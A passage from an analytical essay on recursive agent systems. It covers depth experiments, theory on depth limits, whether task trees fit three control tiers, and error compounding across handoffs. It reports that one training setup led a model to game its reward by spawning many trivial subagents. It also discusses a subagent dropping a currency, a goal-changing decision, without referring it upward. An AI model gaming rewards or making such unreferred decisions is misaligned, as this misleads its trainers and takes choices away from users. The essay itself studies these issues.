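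On Oolong, GPT-5 gained 20 points from the first level of sub-calls and only two from the next two levels combined. This test had 50 questions, so two points equal one question.

The pairs task is the best evidence for deeper recursion, because GPT-5's score rose with each increase in depth. The average cost per question rose only from $0.33 at depth 1 to $0.39 at depth 3. But there were only 20 questions, and it is unclear why the task should need three levels, since one level of sub-calls can sort the questions and ordinary code can do the rest. Perhaps a sub-call with its own session sorts its batch more carefully. The instructions also differ above depth 1, because they have to explain the second kind of sub-call.

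Qwen3-Coder mostly did worse with more depth, except on the research task. Zhang and colleagues blame its frequent syntax errors. At depth 1, only the top-level model has to write working code, while at depth 2 each sub-call may have to as well. If every program had a 5% chance of a fatal error, one program would work 95% of the time, but a program and its ten sub-programs would all work only 57% of the time (0.95¹¹). The real loss is smaller because a model can often repair its mistakes, but an extra level can still hurt a model that writes unreliable code, even if it helps a more reliable one.

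How a model splits a problem can matter more than how many levels of recursion it uses. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive language model of depth 1. Hints about how to split the problems raised this to 65.6% at the same depth.

### Wang's reproduction

Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* repeated part of the experiment in March 2026 with the open-weight models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and added a recursion depth of 2. In the simple retrieval task, the model must find a number hidden in a long, irrelevant text.

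| Task | Model | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| | Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Oolong | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| | Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

Each figure comes from one run on 20 questions, so each question is worth five points. DeepSeek's drop on Oolong from depth 1 to depth 2 is less than two questions and could easily be chance. Its drop from 100% to 70% on retrieval is more convincing because six answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way. That would happen about 3% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

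DeepSeek's 0% on Oolong is misleading. Wang looked at the answers and found that the model had solved the problems but written long explanations instead of the short format that the scoring program expected. The jump to 42.1% therefore doesn't show that recursion gave DeepSeek an ability it lacked. Kimi K2, which scored well alone, lost more than 25 points when it had to use the Python session. The texts had at most about 65,000 tokens, so a model that handles long inputs well had little to gain from splitting them.

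The increase in time is too large to be chance. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to answer a retrieval question on its own, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. It used fewer tokens at depth 2 than at depth 1 (20,100 versus 25,200), so longer output doesn't explain the added delay. Wang attributes much of the delay to sub-calls that ran one after another, often to check answers the model already had. Running sub-calls in parallel would reduce the waiting but not the number of needless checks.

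The logs also contain some odd failures. DeepSeek at depth 2 was asked for the "magic numbers" in a text and gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28 and so on) from its training. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of Python that would print the answer instead of the answer itself. This also happened at depth 1, so the problem is with the Python session as much as with depth.

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink. DeepSeek's results on simple retrieval fit this conclusion, but it is too general, because GPT-5 did better with deeper recursion on the pairs task.

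### Where a task can be split

Each extra level adds a boundary that information has to cross. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, describe when such a boundary does little harm. They draw an agent's work as a graph, with a link from one step to a later step that needs its result. A "bridge" is a link whose removal would split the graph in two. In the web shop, the email to customers might need only one fact from the rest of the job, the date of the switch, so a bridge connects the two. The decision about the troublesome currency needs facts about both the checkout and the customers, so it is harder to separate.

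With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent solved 76.7% of a set of command-line tasks, while three general-purpose multi-agent systems solved 67.5% to 71.5%. On a set of everyday office-style tasks, the single agent scored 53.6% and a system that starts subagents only at predicted bridges scored 71.8%. All these systems had a depth cap of 1, and allowing deeper nesting did not reliably improve the results. This makes sense if a task has no further bridges to split at.

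A long chain of agents doesn't have to lose information. In an experiment in *Harness as a Language* (2026), copying instructions from one agent to the next was more of a problem than the number of levels. Each agent did part of a long job and handed the rest to a new agent. An agent at depth 69 (numbered 70 in the experiment, which counts from 1) still answered correctly because its predecessors had passed on their full histories as variables. In a comparison system, each agent had to copy its instructions into the next agent's prompt, and two important instructions disappeared after dozens of copies.

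### Training a model to delegate

The models in these tests were told to use sub-calls and mostly had no special training for it. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for this with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high reward. Copies of one model act as the main agent, its subagents, their subagents and so on, so the model has to learn both to do tasks and to delegate them.

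Every agent gets its own reward. For an agent with task *X*, let *s*(*X*) be its success, from 0 to 1, and let *C*(*X*) be the set of subtasks that it gave to its direct subagents. The reward is

*R*(*X*) = *s*(*X*) + λ · (1/|*C*(*X*)|) · Σ *s*(*c*), summed over every subtask *c* in *C*(*X*).

The second part is a bonus for good delegation, which depends on the average success of the direct subagents and is zero if there are none. With λ = 0.4, an agent that succeeds and has three subagents, two of which succeed, earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 1.27. Gandhi and colleagues used this bonus only for long documents, where the model delegated too little at first. In their other two main tests, λ was 0, so each agent's reward was its own success.

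The training program runs eight attempts at each task. It compares every agent's reward with the average reward of the main agents in the other seven attempts, and reinforces behaviour that earned more than that average.

Subagents can far outnumber main agents, so the program also gives every depth the same total weight. If eight main agents start five subagents each, and each of those starts four more, there are 8, 40 and 160 agents at depths 0, 1 and 2. A main agent then counts 20 times as much as an agent at depth 2. In a shorter experiment on crafting tasks, the model solved 89% with this weighting and 75% without it. When every subagent received the main agent's reward instead of its own, the weighted version solved 79%.

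Rewarding the subagents' average success avoids a problem that Gandhi and colleagues found in another experiment, where they rewarded the number of successful subagents instead. An agent that failed its own task but started ten subagents on trivial tasks could earn 0.4 × 10 = 4, while one that did the task alone earned 1. The model learned to start many subagents on easy, unnecessary work. Training steps took longer and longer, and after step 40 the success rate fell sharply. A deep or wide agent tree may therefore reflect how developers rewarded the model as well as what the task needed.

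### Crafting tasks up to nine levels deep

The main test was a harder version of TextCraft (the crafting game from the ADaPT experiments) with invented items and recipes. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on the medium tasks, with recursion depth capped at 6, then raised the cap to 12 for testing. The single agent was trained separately and had a context window of 256,000 tokens in the test, enough for every task.

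| Depth of the recipes | Success, single agent | Success, recursive agents | Steps, single / recursive | Seconds, single / recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 (easy) | 97% | 100% | 11 / 21 | 6.6 / 8.8 |
| 4–6 (medium) | 87% | 98% | 60 / 109 | 38.1 / 20.9 |
| 7–9 (hard) | 20% | 88% | 252 / 694 | 180.0 / 73.3 |

The steps and times are averages over the tasks that both systems solved. On hard tasks, the recursive agents took almost three times as many steps but finished in less than half the time, because about 84% of the subagents ran in parallel.

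Even with 25 tries at each hard task, the single agent solved fewer of the tasks than the recursive agents did. It solved 48% of them at least once and used about twice as many steps as the recursive agents.

On hard tasks, the agents often nested more than six levels deep, beyond anything they had done in training. This is good evidence that a model can learn a way of splitting tasks that isn't tied to a fixed number of levels. However, the game made such splitting easier than most jobs would. The agents could look up how many levels of crafting an item needed, whereas a coding agent isn't told the depth of a software fault in advance. The game agents' instructions also recommended further delegation for complex tasks and suggested a budget of eight to ten steps per level.

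### Long documents and web research

The other two main tests gave different depths. The long documents were transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and the web research questions required several searches, each building on the last.

| | Long documents | Web research |
|---|---|---|
| Score, single agent | 0.203 | 24% |
| Score, recursive agents | 0.320 | 40% |
| Steps, single / recursive | 7.1 / 61.5 | 5.2 / 121.2 |
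| Seconds, single / recursive | 12.6 / 175.4 | 13.3 / 233.0 |
| Depth cap | 2 | 4 |
| Depth of successful runs | Nearly always 1 | 2.9 on average where the single agent also succeeded, 4 where it did not |

For long documents, one level of subagents was enough, even though the agents could have used two. The main agent cut the transcript into pieces and gave each piece to a subagent, so a limit of one level would have barely affected performance. A single agent working alone was about 14 times as fast but less accurate, because it mostly searched for keywords instead of reading.

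In web research, the deeper runs were on the questions that the single agent couldn't answer. Gandhi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model spends more effort on harder questions. But the average depth of 4 equals the cap, so all of those runs must have reached it, and some might have gone deeper without it. The result also doesn't prove that the fourth level was necessary, because a struggling agent may keep delegating with little benefit. Testing this would require running the same trained model with caps of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The test had only 50 questions, of which the recursive agents answered 20 and the single agent 12.

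On questions that both systems answered, the recursive agents took about 18 times as long and used 28 times as many tokens. Only 1.6% of the subagents ran in parallel, because most searches had to wait for an earlier result.

Recursion made no lasting difference on an easier task, finding the one email that answers a question. The recursive agents learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

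These results suggest that the right depth varies with the task. One level was enough for reading long documents, while the crafting agents used seven or more on the hardest recipes. A cap of three levels wouldn't hurt document reading, but it would force the crafting agents to do much larger pieces of work without splitting them further. Training probably also explains some of the contrast with Wang's results, though the models and tasks differed too.

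### What a fixed depth rules out

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) addresses mathematically what a depth limit rules out for every possible model, which experiments can't show. In the paper's basic system, a model can pause its work and call itself on a subtask in a fresh context, and only the answer goes back to the caller. Each context can hold at most about *S* tokens, including the input, but any number of paused contexts can be stored.

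With depth 0 for a model that never calls itself, they prove the following:

| Depth | Problems the system can solve with contexts of size *S* | If *S* is polynomial in the length of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Those that take up to about *S* steps, and none that need much more than *S*² | P |
| Limited to a constant | Those that need memory of about *S* | PSPACE |
| Unlimited | Those that take up to 2^(*cS*) steps, for any constant *c* | EXPTIME |

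P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. PSPACE (polynomial memory) and EXPTIME (exponential time) are familiar from HTN planning.

A single agent that repeatedly replaces its context with a summary can solve the same problems as a system with a fixed number of subagent levels. No other way of managing a single context can solve more problems.

The boundary between these two classes is similar in planning. When subtasks have a fixed order, planning crosses it once a task can recur anywhere, not only as its own last subtask. In both settings, the added power comes from returning to unfinished work after a subtask ends. An agent that hands on all its remaining work, like those in the 69-step chain, has nothing to return to, so a summary could replace the chain.

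With polynomial contexts, unlimited recursion depth is strictly more powerful than constant depth only if PSPACE and EXPTIME are different classes. Yang and colleagues assume they are, as most computer scientists do, but don't prove it.

Their proof for unlimited depth shows how a model can carry out a very long computation using small contexts. To find the state of a computer after step *t*, the model calls itself to find the state after step *t* − 1 and the symbol the computer was reading then, and works out the next state from these. That call needs the state after step *t* − 2, and so on back to the start. Each context needs only the input, a few answers and some numbers such as *t*. For a million steps, *t* takes just 20 binary digits, but the calls may nest about a million deep.

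In general, the construction in the proof may need a recursion depth that grows exponentially with the size of the context. It also repeats work, so the bound on the number of calls grows as 4^*t*, or about a trillion for 20 steps, unless the system stores and reuses earlier answers. The theorem shows what is possible in principle, but nobody could run this construction on a long computation.

The theorems therefore don't support raising a depth cap from 3 to 5, or even to 300, since all of these are constants and are in the same row of the table. A higher cap may still help in practice, as the crafting results suggest, but for reasons the theorems don't cover, such as a model's tendency to make mistakes in long contexts.

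The limit on constant depth also depends on where a system can store information. Yang and colleagues treat tools as functions that always return the same output for the same input. A file that an agent can change and reread doesn't fit this description. With enough files, even a single agent could carry out the million-step computation by recording the computer's state after every step. A coding agent with a depth cap of 3 and a large disk is therefore not confined to PSPACE.

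### Small contexts in practice

Yang and colleagues also tested the call-and-return design on 4×4 Go. Small models learned to reproduce the search that proves whether the player to move can force a win. One model wrote the whole search in a single context, another could delete finished parts, and the recursive model put each position in its own context.

| Model | Correct searches, familiar lengths | Correct searches, longer than in training | Largest context, in tokens |
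|---|---|---|---|
| Single context | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| Single context with deletion | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Recursive | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

The relative advantage was much larger on long searches. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, a follow-up by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), offers an explanation. (Their "recursive language models" use this call-and-return design, not the Python session.) A model that sees all the earlier work can learn shortcuts. For example, if the answer to an inner step often equals the final answer in the training problems, the model may learn to copy it, which fails on new problems. A model that sees only the current subtask can't learn this shortcut because it doesn't see the inner step's answer.

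This is a reason to isolate subtasks and let the number of levels grow with the problem. It depends on the subtask's description containing everything the model needs. A Go position does, but a description of a web shop's currency problem doesn't always.

The theorems and experiments apply to the three tiers as a design rule, because a depth cap changes what a system can do. They aren't evidence against using the tiers as labels, since marking every call in a million-level tree as strategic, tactical or operational doesn't reduce what the tree can compute.

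## Can a recursive tree be fitted into three tiers?

An auditor can write "strategic", "tactical" or "operational" next to every task in any log. The question is whether some rule for doing this is better than handing out the labels at random. A tier assignment worth having should meet three conditions:

1. It uses all three tiers.
2. It never places a subtask in a higher tier than its parent. Otherwise the tiers would be categories with no top or bottom.
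3. It isn't arbitrary. Each boundary lies where it does because the tasks on either side differ in some way, and two auditors who read the same log would put it in the same place.

Conditions 1 and 2 require the root to be strategic, because no other task can outrank it and the strategic tier would otherwise be empty. From there, the labels along any branch can only stay the same or drop. Condition 3 is much harder to meet.

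### How many ways there are to cut a tree

The simplest assignments give whole depths to tiers, so that all tasks at the same depth get the same label. A tree with *n* depths, counting the root's, has *n* − 1 gaps between neighbouring depths. The auditor has to choose two of these gaps as boundaries, which can be done in

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 ways.

| Number of depths | Depth of the deepest task | Ways to cut into three tiers |
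|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 11 | 10 | 45 |

Only a tree with exactly three depths can be divided by depth into three tiers in just one way. Textbook examples often have three rows, which may be why three tiers look so natural in them. The system that solved a million-step task has only two depths, too few to divide into three tiers this way.

An auditor who labels tasks one by one has far more choice. The move to the new payment provider has eight named tasks. The root has three branches: the email, the data move with its copy, and a chain of four tasks that runs from rebuilding the checkout through the currencies and the decision to the file edit. If labels can't rise along a branch, these branches allow 3, 6 and 15 labellings, which gives 3 × 6 × 15 = 270 combinations. Of these, 59 leave the tactical or the operational tier empty. The other 211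 all meet conditions 1 and 2.

### Four rules for the payment-provider tree

Four rules seem reasonable enough to try:

- **Position:** the root is strategic, tasks without subtasks are operational, and everything in between is tactical.
- **Duration:** tasks that take an hour or more are strategic, those that take at least a minute are tactical, and shorter ones are operational.
- **Function:** tasks that set or change goals are strategic, those that choose means are tactical, and those that act are operational.
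- **Relation to the parent:** if a task is strategic, its subtasks are tactical and their subtasks are operational.

| Task | Position | Duration | Function | Relation, counted from the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the web shop (depth 0, three days) | Strategic | Strategic | Strategic | Strategic |
| Email all customers (depth 1, seconds) | Operational | Operational | Operational | Tactical |
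| Copy the records (depth 2, six hours) | Operational | Strategic | Operational | Operational |
| Decide to drop a currency (depth 3, minutes) | Tactical | Tactical | Strategic | No label left |
| Edit one file (depth 4, seconds) | Operational | Operational | Operational | No label left |

The copy and the currency decision each fall into different tiers depending on whether the auditor sorts by position, duration or function. The email falls into the same tier under all three criteria, but this is misleading because it groups a message nobody can recall with an edit anyone can reverse. An auditor could add a rule that irreversible tasks are strategic. This works for the email, whose parent is the root. But if an agent sent such a message from depth 6, the auditor would have to make all the tasks above it strategic too, to satisfy condition 2.

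The duration rule looks closest to Michon's. *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2023), a definition from the British standards body BSI, applies Michon's time constants and counts anything that takes longer than seconds as strategic. With these thresholds, the email and the file edit would be tactical, the other three tasks would be strategic, and the operational tier would be empty. The thresholds in the table avoid this only because they suit this example. The labels also depend on the equipment. A faster connection that cut the copy from six hours to 30 seconds would move it from the strategic tier to the operational one, although the agent would be doing the same thing.

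Even in driving, the time an activity takes is a doubtful guide to its rank in the control hierarchy. *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, by Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, places choosing a destination above monitoring the car and traffic. Yet choosing a destination typically takes minutes, while monitoring lasts from ten minutes to the whole trip.

A better version of the rule would measure how long a task's result guides later work. *Hierarchies in Action and Motor Control* (Uithol, van Rooij and colleagues, 2012) proposes a similar measure for the brain, in which a goal ranks above a movement because it stays stable for longer and so influences more of what happens. By this measure, the currency decision outranks the copy, since it takes minutes but constrains the rest of the job. However, the measure only ranks tasks and doesn't show where to divide the ranking into tiers. Uithol and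 colleagues think it unlikely that human action control has a fixed whole number of layers.

Only the function rule, out of the four, singles out the currency decision. The owner presumably wanted the shop to keep serving its existing customers, so dropping a currency changes the goal. But the decision's parent, carrying over the currencies, is only a choice of means. A strategic task therefore lies below a tactical one, which violates condition 2. The auditor can demote the decision, which hides it, or promote its parent and grandparent, which makes "rebuild the checkout" strategic only because of a decision two levels below it.

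Drivers avoid this problem by going back to planning the trip when the motorway is blocked, rather than choosing another route as part of overtaking a lorry. An agent can do the same by reporting the currency problem and leaving the choice to the lead agent or the user, and the decision then belongs directly below the root. *FRACTAL* (Dan and Taliyan, 2026) includes a step like this in its design for recursive teams of agents. Each child team receives a contract that lists the conditions that would invalidate it, and reports upwards only if there is a breach. Whether the function rule produces orderly tiers thus depends on how the agents handle such decisions. A strategic task deep in a tree can mean either that the auditor made a mistake or that a subagent decided something it should have referred upwards.

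Some evidence suggests that sorting by function is informative. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open language model, nine core contributors rated how much autonomy AI agents could have in 11 kinds of research work, on a five-point scale. Running experiments and deploying models reached 4, while designing architectures and learning algorithms was at 2 and never exceeded 3. Nine insiders are a small sample, and "operational" in their report means running things, not steering and braking. But the ratings varied with the kind of work, which a task's depth in the tree would not reveal on its own.

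The relation rule correctly reflects that every subtask is a means to its parent and an end for its own subtasks. But counting from the root uses up the three labels by depth 2. The subagent could instead count from its own assignment, the checkout, which would make the currency decision operational. Counting from "carry over the currencies" would make the same decision tactical. All these readings are correct, so the rule can label any three consecutive levels of a tree, however deep, but it doesn't give each task a single tier.

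### Published mappings

Researchers who compare software agents with cars mostly borrow the six automation levels, not the three tiers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the levels into grades of agent autonomy, and *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) pairs each stage of coding automation with one of the levels. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, is a little closer to the tiers because its levels depend partly on whether the user or the agent plans and splits the task. But it grades how people and agents share a task and doesn't sort the subtasks.

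*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) seems to be the closest attempt to apply the driving task's ranking of decisions to software. Tan says that one decision dominates another if its outcome determines the other's options, information or standard of success, and names five levels of decision. In a database, for example, people first decide how fast it must answer (purpose), then which components it has (design), which algorithms those components use (implementation) and which settings the algorithms run with (policy). The running program then decides which item to remove from memory at a given moment (runtime). Tan compares purpose to a passenger's choice of destination, which defines what the drive is.

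This makes five ranks, or four below purpose. Tan bases the number on the stages at which decisions about software become fixed, when people design, write, configure and run it. These stages exist independently of the ranking. Dominance alone wouldn't set the number of ranks, because each task from the root to the file edit defines the next one, so a longer chain would need more ranks.

Tan also concedes that the boundary between implementation and policy is conventional. A threshold is policy if it is in a settings file and implementation if it is written into the program. Likewise, deleting a currency from the web shop's list is a policy change if the list is in a settings file and an implementation change if it is in the code. Dropping a currency also raises the question of which customers the shop should serve, which belongs to purpose, so the decision involves levels from the top of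 Tan's ranking nearly to the bottom.

Some designs for language-model agents have exactly three layers, but the layers divide different things. *OrgAgent* (2026) arranges agents like a company, with a governance layer that plans, an execution layer that solves the task and a compliance layer that produces and checks the final answer. These layers are stages of work, and the bottom one comes last. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts information, coordination and agents in separate layers so that engineers can change one without changing the others.

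*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes the boldest case for three tiers. Its layers concern the user, the operating conditions and the agent's functions. The middle layer defines the conditions in which the system may operate and a planned safe state for when it leaves them, both ideas borrowed from automated driving. For example, a hospital robot might be physically able to cross a crowded corridor, but hospital policy may forbid it at certain hours. The middle layer checks a plan as a whole and restricts it if necessary, so an auditor can't use it to determine which tier each subtask belongs to. All three designs have three tiers, as Michon's model does, but they draw the boundaries between tiers differently from Michon and from one another.

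### The argument against a natural fit

The trouble with all these rules suggests that recursive trees have no natural tiers at all. The argument for that conclusion goes as follows:

1. Tasks fall into natural tiers only if the tiers differ in a stable way, in kind or in time scale.
2. Driving has such a difference because physics and traffic impose it.
3. In a recursive system, the agents at every node can be identical.
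4. Therefore nothing in the tree fixes where the cuts belong.

One objection to premise 1 is that a boundary can be useful without being natural. People don't mature overnight at eighteen, but a shared age of adulthood prevents many disputes. The makers of AI agents could likewise agree that depths 0 and 1 are strategic, depths 2 and 3 tactical, and the rest operational. Two auditors would then always reach the same answer. This is a fair point, but people would still be choosing the cuts, not finding them. Depth would also be a poor basis for the convention, because a better model can flatten the tree while the work stays the same.

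Premise 2 is too strong. Driver models have two to five tiers, and even those with three don't always use Michon's. *A Three-Level Control Architecture for Autonomous Vehicle Driving* (Miura, Ito and Shirai, 1997) has three levels but no strategic one. Above the tactical level is a "meta-tactical" level, which determines which planning procedure to run and when. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also has three levels, but divides them by how much reasoning and social understanding the driving requires.

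Physics does set deadlines for driving. A car that drifts sideways at half a metre per second leaves a motorway lane in about two seconds, whoever is driving. The web shop's file edit has no such deadline, so the agent could spend a second or a day on it. A weaker form of premise 2 therefore still holds: driving has a stable order of time scales, though not necessarily three of them.

Premise 3 describes real systems. In the one that Gandhi and colleagues trained, for example, every agent is a copy of the same model. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to split tasks, solve them and judge the results, so all three functions are available everywhere in the tree. In Dan and Taliyan's design, a team working out which market to enter has the same five components as one working out which pricing page to test. They chose this uniform structure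 so that they could derive limits on communication and cost once and apply them at every depth, but they have not measured how well the design performs.

One reply is that such agents aren't quite identical. Dan and Taliyan let the prompts, tools and clock speed vary from node to node, and premise 1 requires a difference in speed. But a natural cut also needs an uneven gap between speeds. If each level ran ten times as fast as the one above, the levels would have a clear order and every gap would be the same, so the speeds would give no reason to cut at one place rather than another.

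Some systems have a clear boundary between tiers. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), a language model observes the whole game and occasionally assigns each player a skill, while small trained networks carry out the skills at high frequency from what each player can see. The two parts differ in kind, speed and information, but the boundary between them gives only two tiers. Differences in kind also don't always separate upper levels from lower ones. In *ReAcTree* (2025), nodes that plan alternate with nodes that only determine how the planners below them run, so the kind of node changes at every level.

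A more serious objection to the step from premise 3 to the conclusion is that the tiers sort tasks, not the people who do them. One driver plans the trip, overtakes the lorry and holds the wheel, but these tasks still belong to different tiers. Identical agents could likewise carry out very different kinds of tasks.

This objection succeeds, and to meet it the argument must also assume that the way tasks differ by depth varies from job to job. That seems true of general-purpose agents. In the web shop, a goal changes at depth 3 and a routine copy runs at depth 2, and the next request might reverse this. The assumption may well be false for an agent that does only one kind of job. A warehouse robot might always choose a parcel, then a path, then a motor speed, and its designers could reasonably call these three tiers. The argument should therefore conclude only that the shape of a recursive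 tree doesn't determine where to divide it into tiers, though the jobs a particular agent does sometimes can.

### A middle tier of any size

The best defence of three tiers is that a tree of any depth has a definite top and bottom. The top is the user's request, and the bottom consists of the actions that an agent carries out directly. Everything between them belongs to a middle tier, which can hold any number of levels. This gives a reason for the position rule, and the arrangement resembles the design of the three-layer robots whose middle layer could contain its own task tree.

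The defence meets conditions 1 and 2 for every tree of depth 2 or more. It also does fairly well on condition 3. The upper boundary separates what the user asked for from what an agent decided to do about it, and the lower boundary separates planning from acting. Auditors can find both boundaries in a log without interpreting the tasks.

The lower boundary can also be put to practical use. Lyu and colleagues treat tasks without subtasks as the ones that solve the problem and the tasks above them as ones that organise the work. In training, they reward each act of delegation in a successful tree according to its share of those final tasks:

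share = final tasks below this delegation / final tasks in the whole tree.

In the web shop, the final tasks are the email, the copy and the file edit, so handing over the checkout would earn a share of one third. This reward helped when subtasks depended on one another and added little when they were nearly independent. A task's position at the bottom of a tree is therefore somewhat informative, although the formula gives the same weight to a routine copy and an email that cannot be recalled.

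The weakness of the defence is that a reader learns little from the label "tactical". Suppose every compound task has three subtasks and the tree goes down to depth 10. The tree then has one strategic task, 59,049 operational tasks, and 29,523 tactical tasks at nine different depths. A reader can infer from the label that an agent chose the task and then split it further, but not how far the task is from the user's request, how much the agent knew when it chose the task, or whether the choice changed the goal. By contrast, when a driving instructor calls something tactical, the learner at least knows that it takes seconds and involves other traffic.

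Many of the choices that users care about are in this middle tier. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), users of coding agents want to redirect subgoals while a task is under way and leave the low-level actions to the agent. The web shop's owner might want a say in the currency but not in the order in which the agent copies the records' tables. If both choices involve further subtasks, both are tactical, and the tier does not distinguish them.

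An auditor could number the levels inside the middle tier, from tactical 1 to tactical 9, but "tactical 3" would then mean only that a task is at depth 3 and was split further. Planning raises a similar problem. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the user controls long-term planning and the agent helps on request, and it lists the boundary between long-term and short-term planning as an open question for developers. A middle tier that can hold any number of levels avoids that question by putting every plan an agent makes in the same tier.

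### One boundary instead of two

If the middle tier is so uninformative, it may be better to keep only the boundary between setting goals and pursuing them. This boundary also has support that doesn't depend on the tree. The driving standard leaves the choice of destination to the user, and Hollnagel and colleagues separate the purpose of driving from the act of driving because the purpose concerns efficiency and the act concerns safety. Tan leaves purpose to humans, however much of a system an AI may rewrite. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) similarly describes current agents as systems that receive a goal, split it into subtasks and carry them out.

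It is also more stable than the full three tiers. Three changes to the web shop's agent show this:

| Change | Effect on the three tiers | Effect on the goal boundary |
|---|---|---|
| The copy takes 30 seconds instead of six hours | By duration, the copy drops from strategic to operational | None |
| The agent can only send keystrokes, so it must split the file edit | By position, the edit rises from operational to tactical | None |
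| A better model rebuilds the checkout without splitting it | By position, the checkout becomes operational and the currency decision vanishes from the tree | Dropping the currency still changes the goal |

The last row has a drawback, because task labels cannot mark a decision that is no longer a separate task. The goal boundary applies to decisions, wherever they are made, and only sometimes to whole tasks.

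The boundary between goals and means also doesn't quite match the one between Michon's strategic and tactical tiers. An older Dutch study, *Analyse van de rijtaak systeemanalytische gezichtspunten*, puts the choice of destination and mode of transport on one level and the choice of route on the next. Michon's strategic tier contains both levels. A destination is a goal and a route is a means of getting there, so the boundary between goals and means falls within that tier.

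A harder problem is that agents set goals all the time. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) stresses that in military uses, agents built on language models create subgoals and shift their priorities as circumstances change, rather than simply pursuing a commander's stated intention. In the system by Lyu and colleagues, every parent writes the success criteria for each subtask it delegates. If all of this counts as setting goals, the boundary reappears at every node, and the single line is no better than the sliding window of the relation rule.

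The boundary holds only under a narrower definition, in which a decision sets a goal if it changes what would count as success for the user's original request. Writing a criterion such as "all customer records arrive intact" doesn't do this, because it serves the request. Dropping a currency that a tenth of the customers use probably does, but a user who wrote only "move the shop to the new provider" left the matter open. The weakness of this definition is that two careful auditors could disagree about such a case, which they would not have done under the position rule.

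The user can remove much of the doubt by writing down what success means before the work starts. Lyu and colleagues have each parent agent do this for its subtasks and freeze the criteria before the child agent begins, so that nobody can fit them to the result. If the web shop's owner had listed "customers can still pay in every currency they use now", both auditors would count the currency decision as a change of goal, whether an agent made it at depth 1 or depth 9.

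## What an autonomy scale misses when it counts three tiers

An autonomy scale grades how independently a system works, which helps buyers and regulators decide how closely people should supervise it. If such a scale used the three tiers and described each agent system by whether it handles strategic, tactical and operational tasks, two systems could get the same description even if one had 28 times as many tasks as the other.

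### Two systems with the same description

In both systems, every compound task splits into three subtasks, and a separate agent handles each task. The smaller system goes down to depth 2 and the larger one to depth 5. An auditor labels the tasks by position, so every task between the user's request and the primitive tasks counts as tactical.

| | Smaller system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic tasks | 1 | 1 |
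| Tactical tasks | 3 | 120 |
| Operational tasks | 9 | 243 |
| All tasks | 13 | 364 |
| Chance that an instruction reaches a given primitive task intact | 90% | 77% |
| Chance that every primitive task succeeds | 91% | 9% |

An instruction passes through two handoffs on its way to a primitive task in the smaller system and five in the larger one. If each handoff keeps it intact 95% of the time, it arrives intact 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time in the smaller system and 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% in the larger one. If the instructions are right and each primitive task succeeds 99% of the time, a job that needs all of them succeeds 0.99⁹ ≈ 91% of the time in the smaller system and 0.99²⁴³ ≈ 9% in the larger one (last row).

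Both calculations treat failures as independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. Agents built on the same model often share weaknesses, so their failures may coincide. This would help the larger system. In the extreme case, where its 243 primitive tasks either all succeed or all fail, the job succeeds 99% of the time.

The 77% applies to one primitive task. The larger system has 363 handoffs, and the chance that none of them garbles an instruction is about one in 120 million, compared with 54% for the smaller system's 12. Most real jobs can still succeed with a few garbled instructions, but only if someone notices the ones that matter.

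The 95% is only an illustration, because the real rate depends on the model and on what the agents have to pass on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports a loss at handoff for all six models tested when agents had to pass on rules they had worked out themselves. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) argues that results in a relay of agents depend mainly on how faithfully each agent copies the message, and cites another team's finding that accuracy collapsed within five stages. But the chain of agents described earlier still worked after 69 handoffs, so a developer can raise the rate well above 95% without making the tree shallower.

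### Voting can stop errors from compounding

The 9% figure also applies only if nobody checks the work. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues show how much difference checking can make. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system got every move right using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is now well out of date.

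The system handles each move as follows:

1. An agent receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. It returns the next move and the position that results.
3. The program discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, since a confused model often produces both.
4. More agents answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
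5. The winning position goes to the agent that makes the next move.

Suppose that an agent is right with probability *p* and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for voting. If an answer needs a lead of *k* votes, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

The table applies this formula to the larger of the two example systems, with *p* = 0.99.

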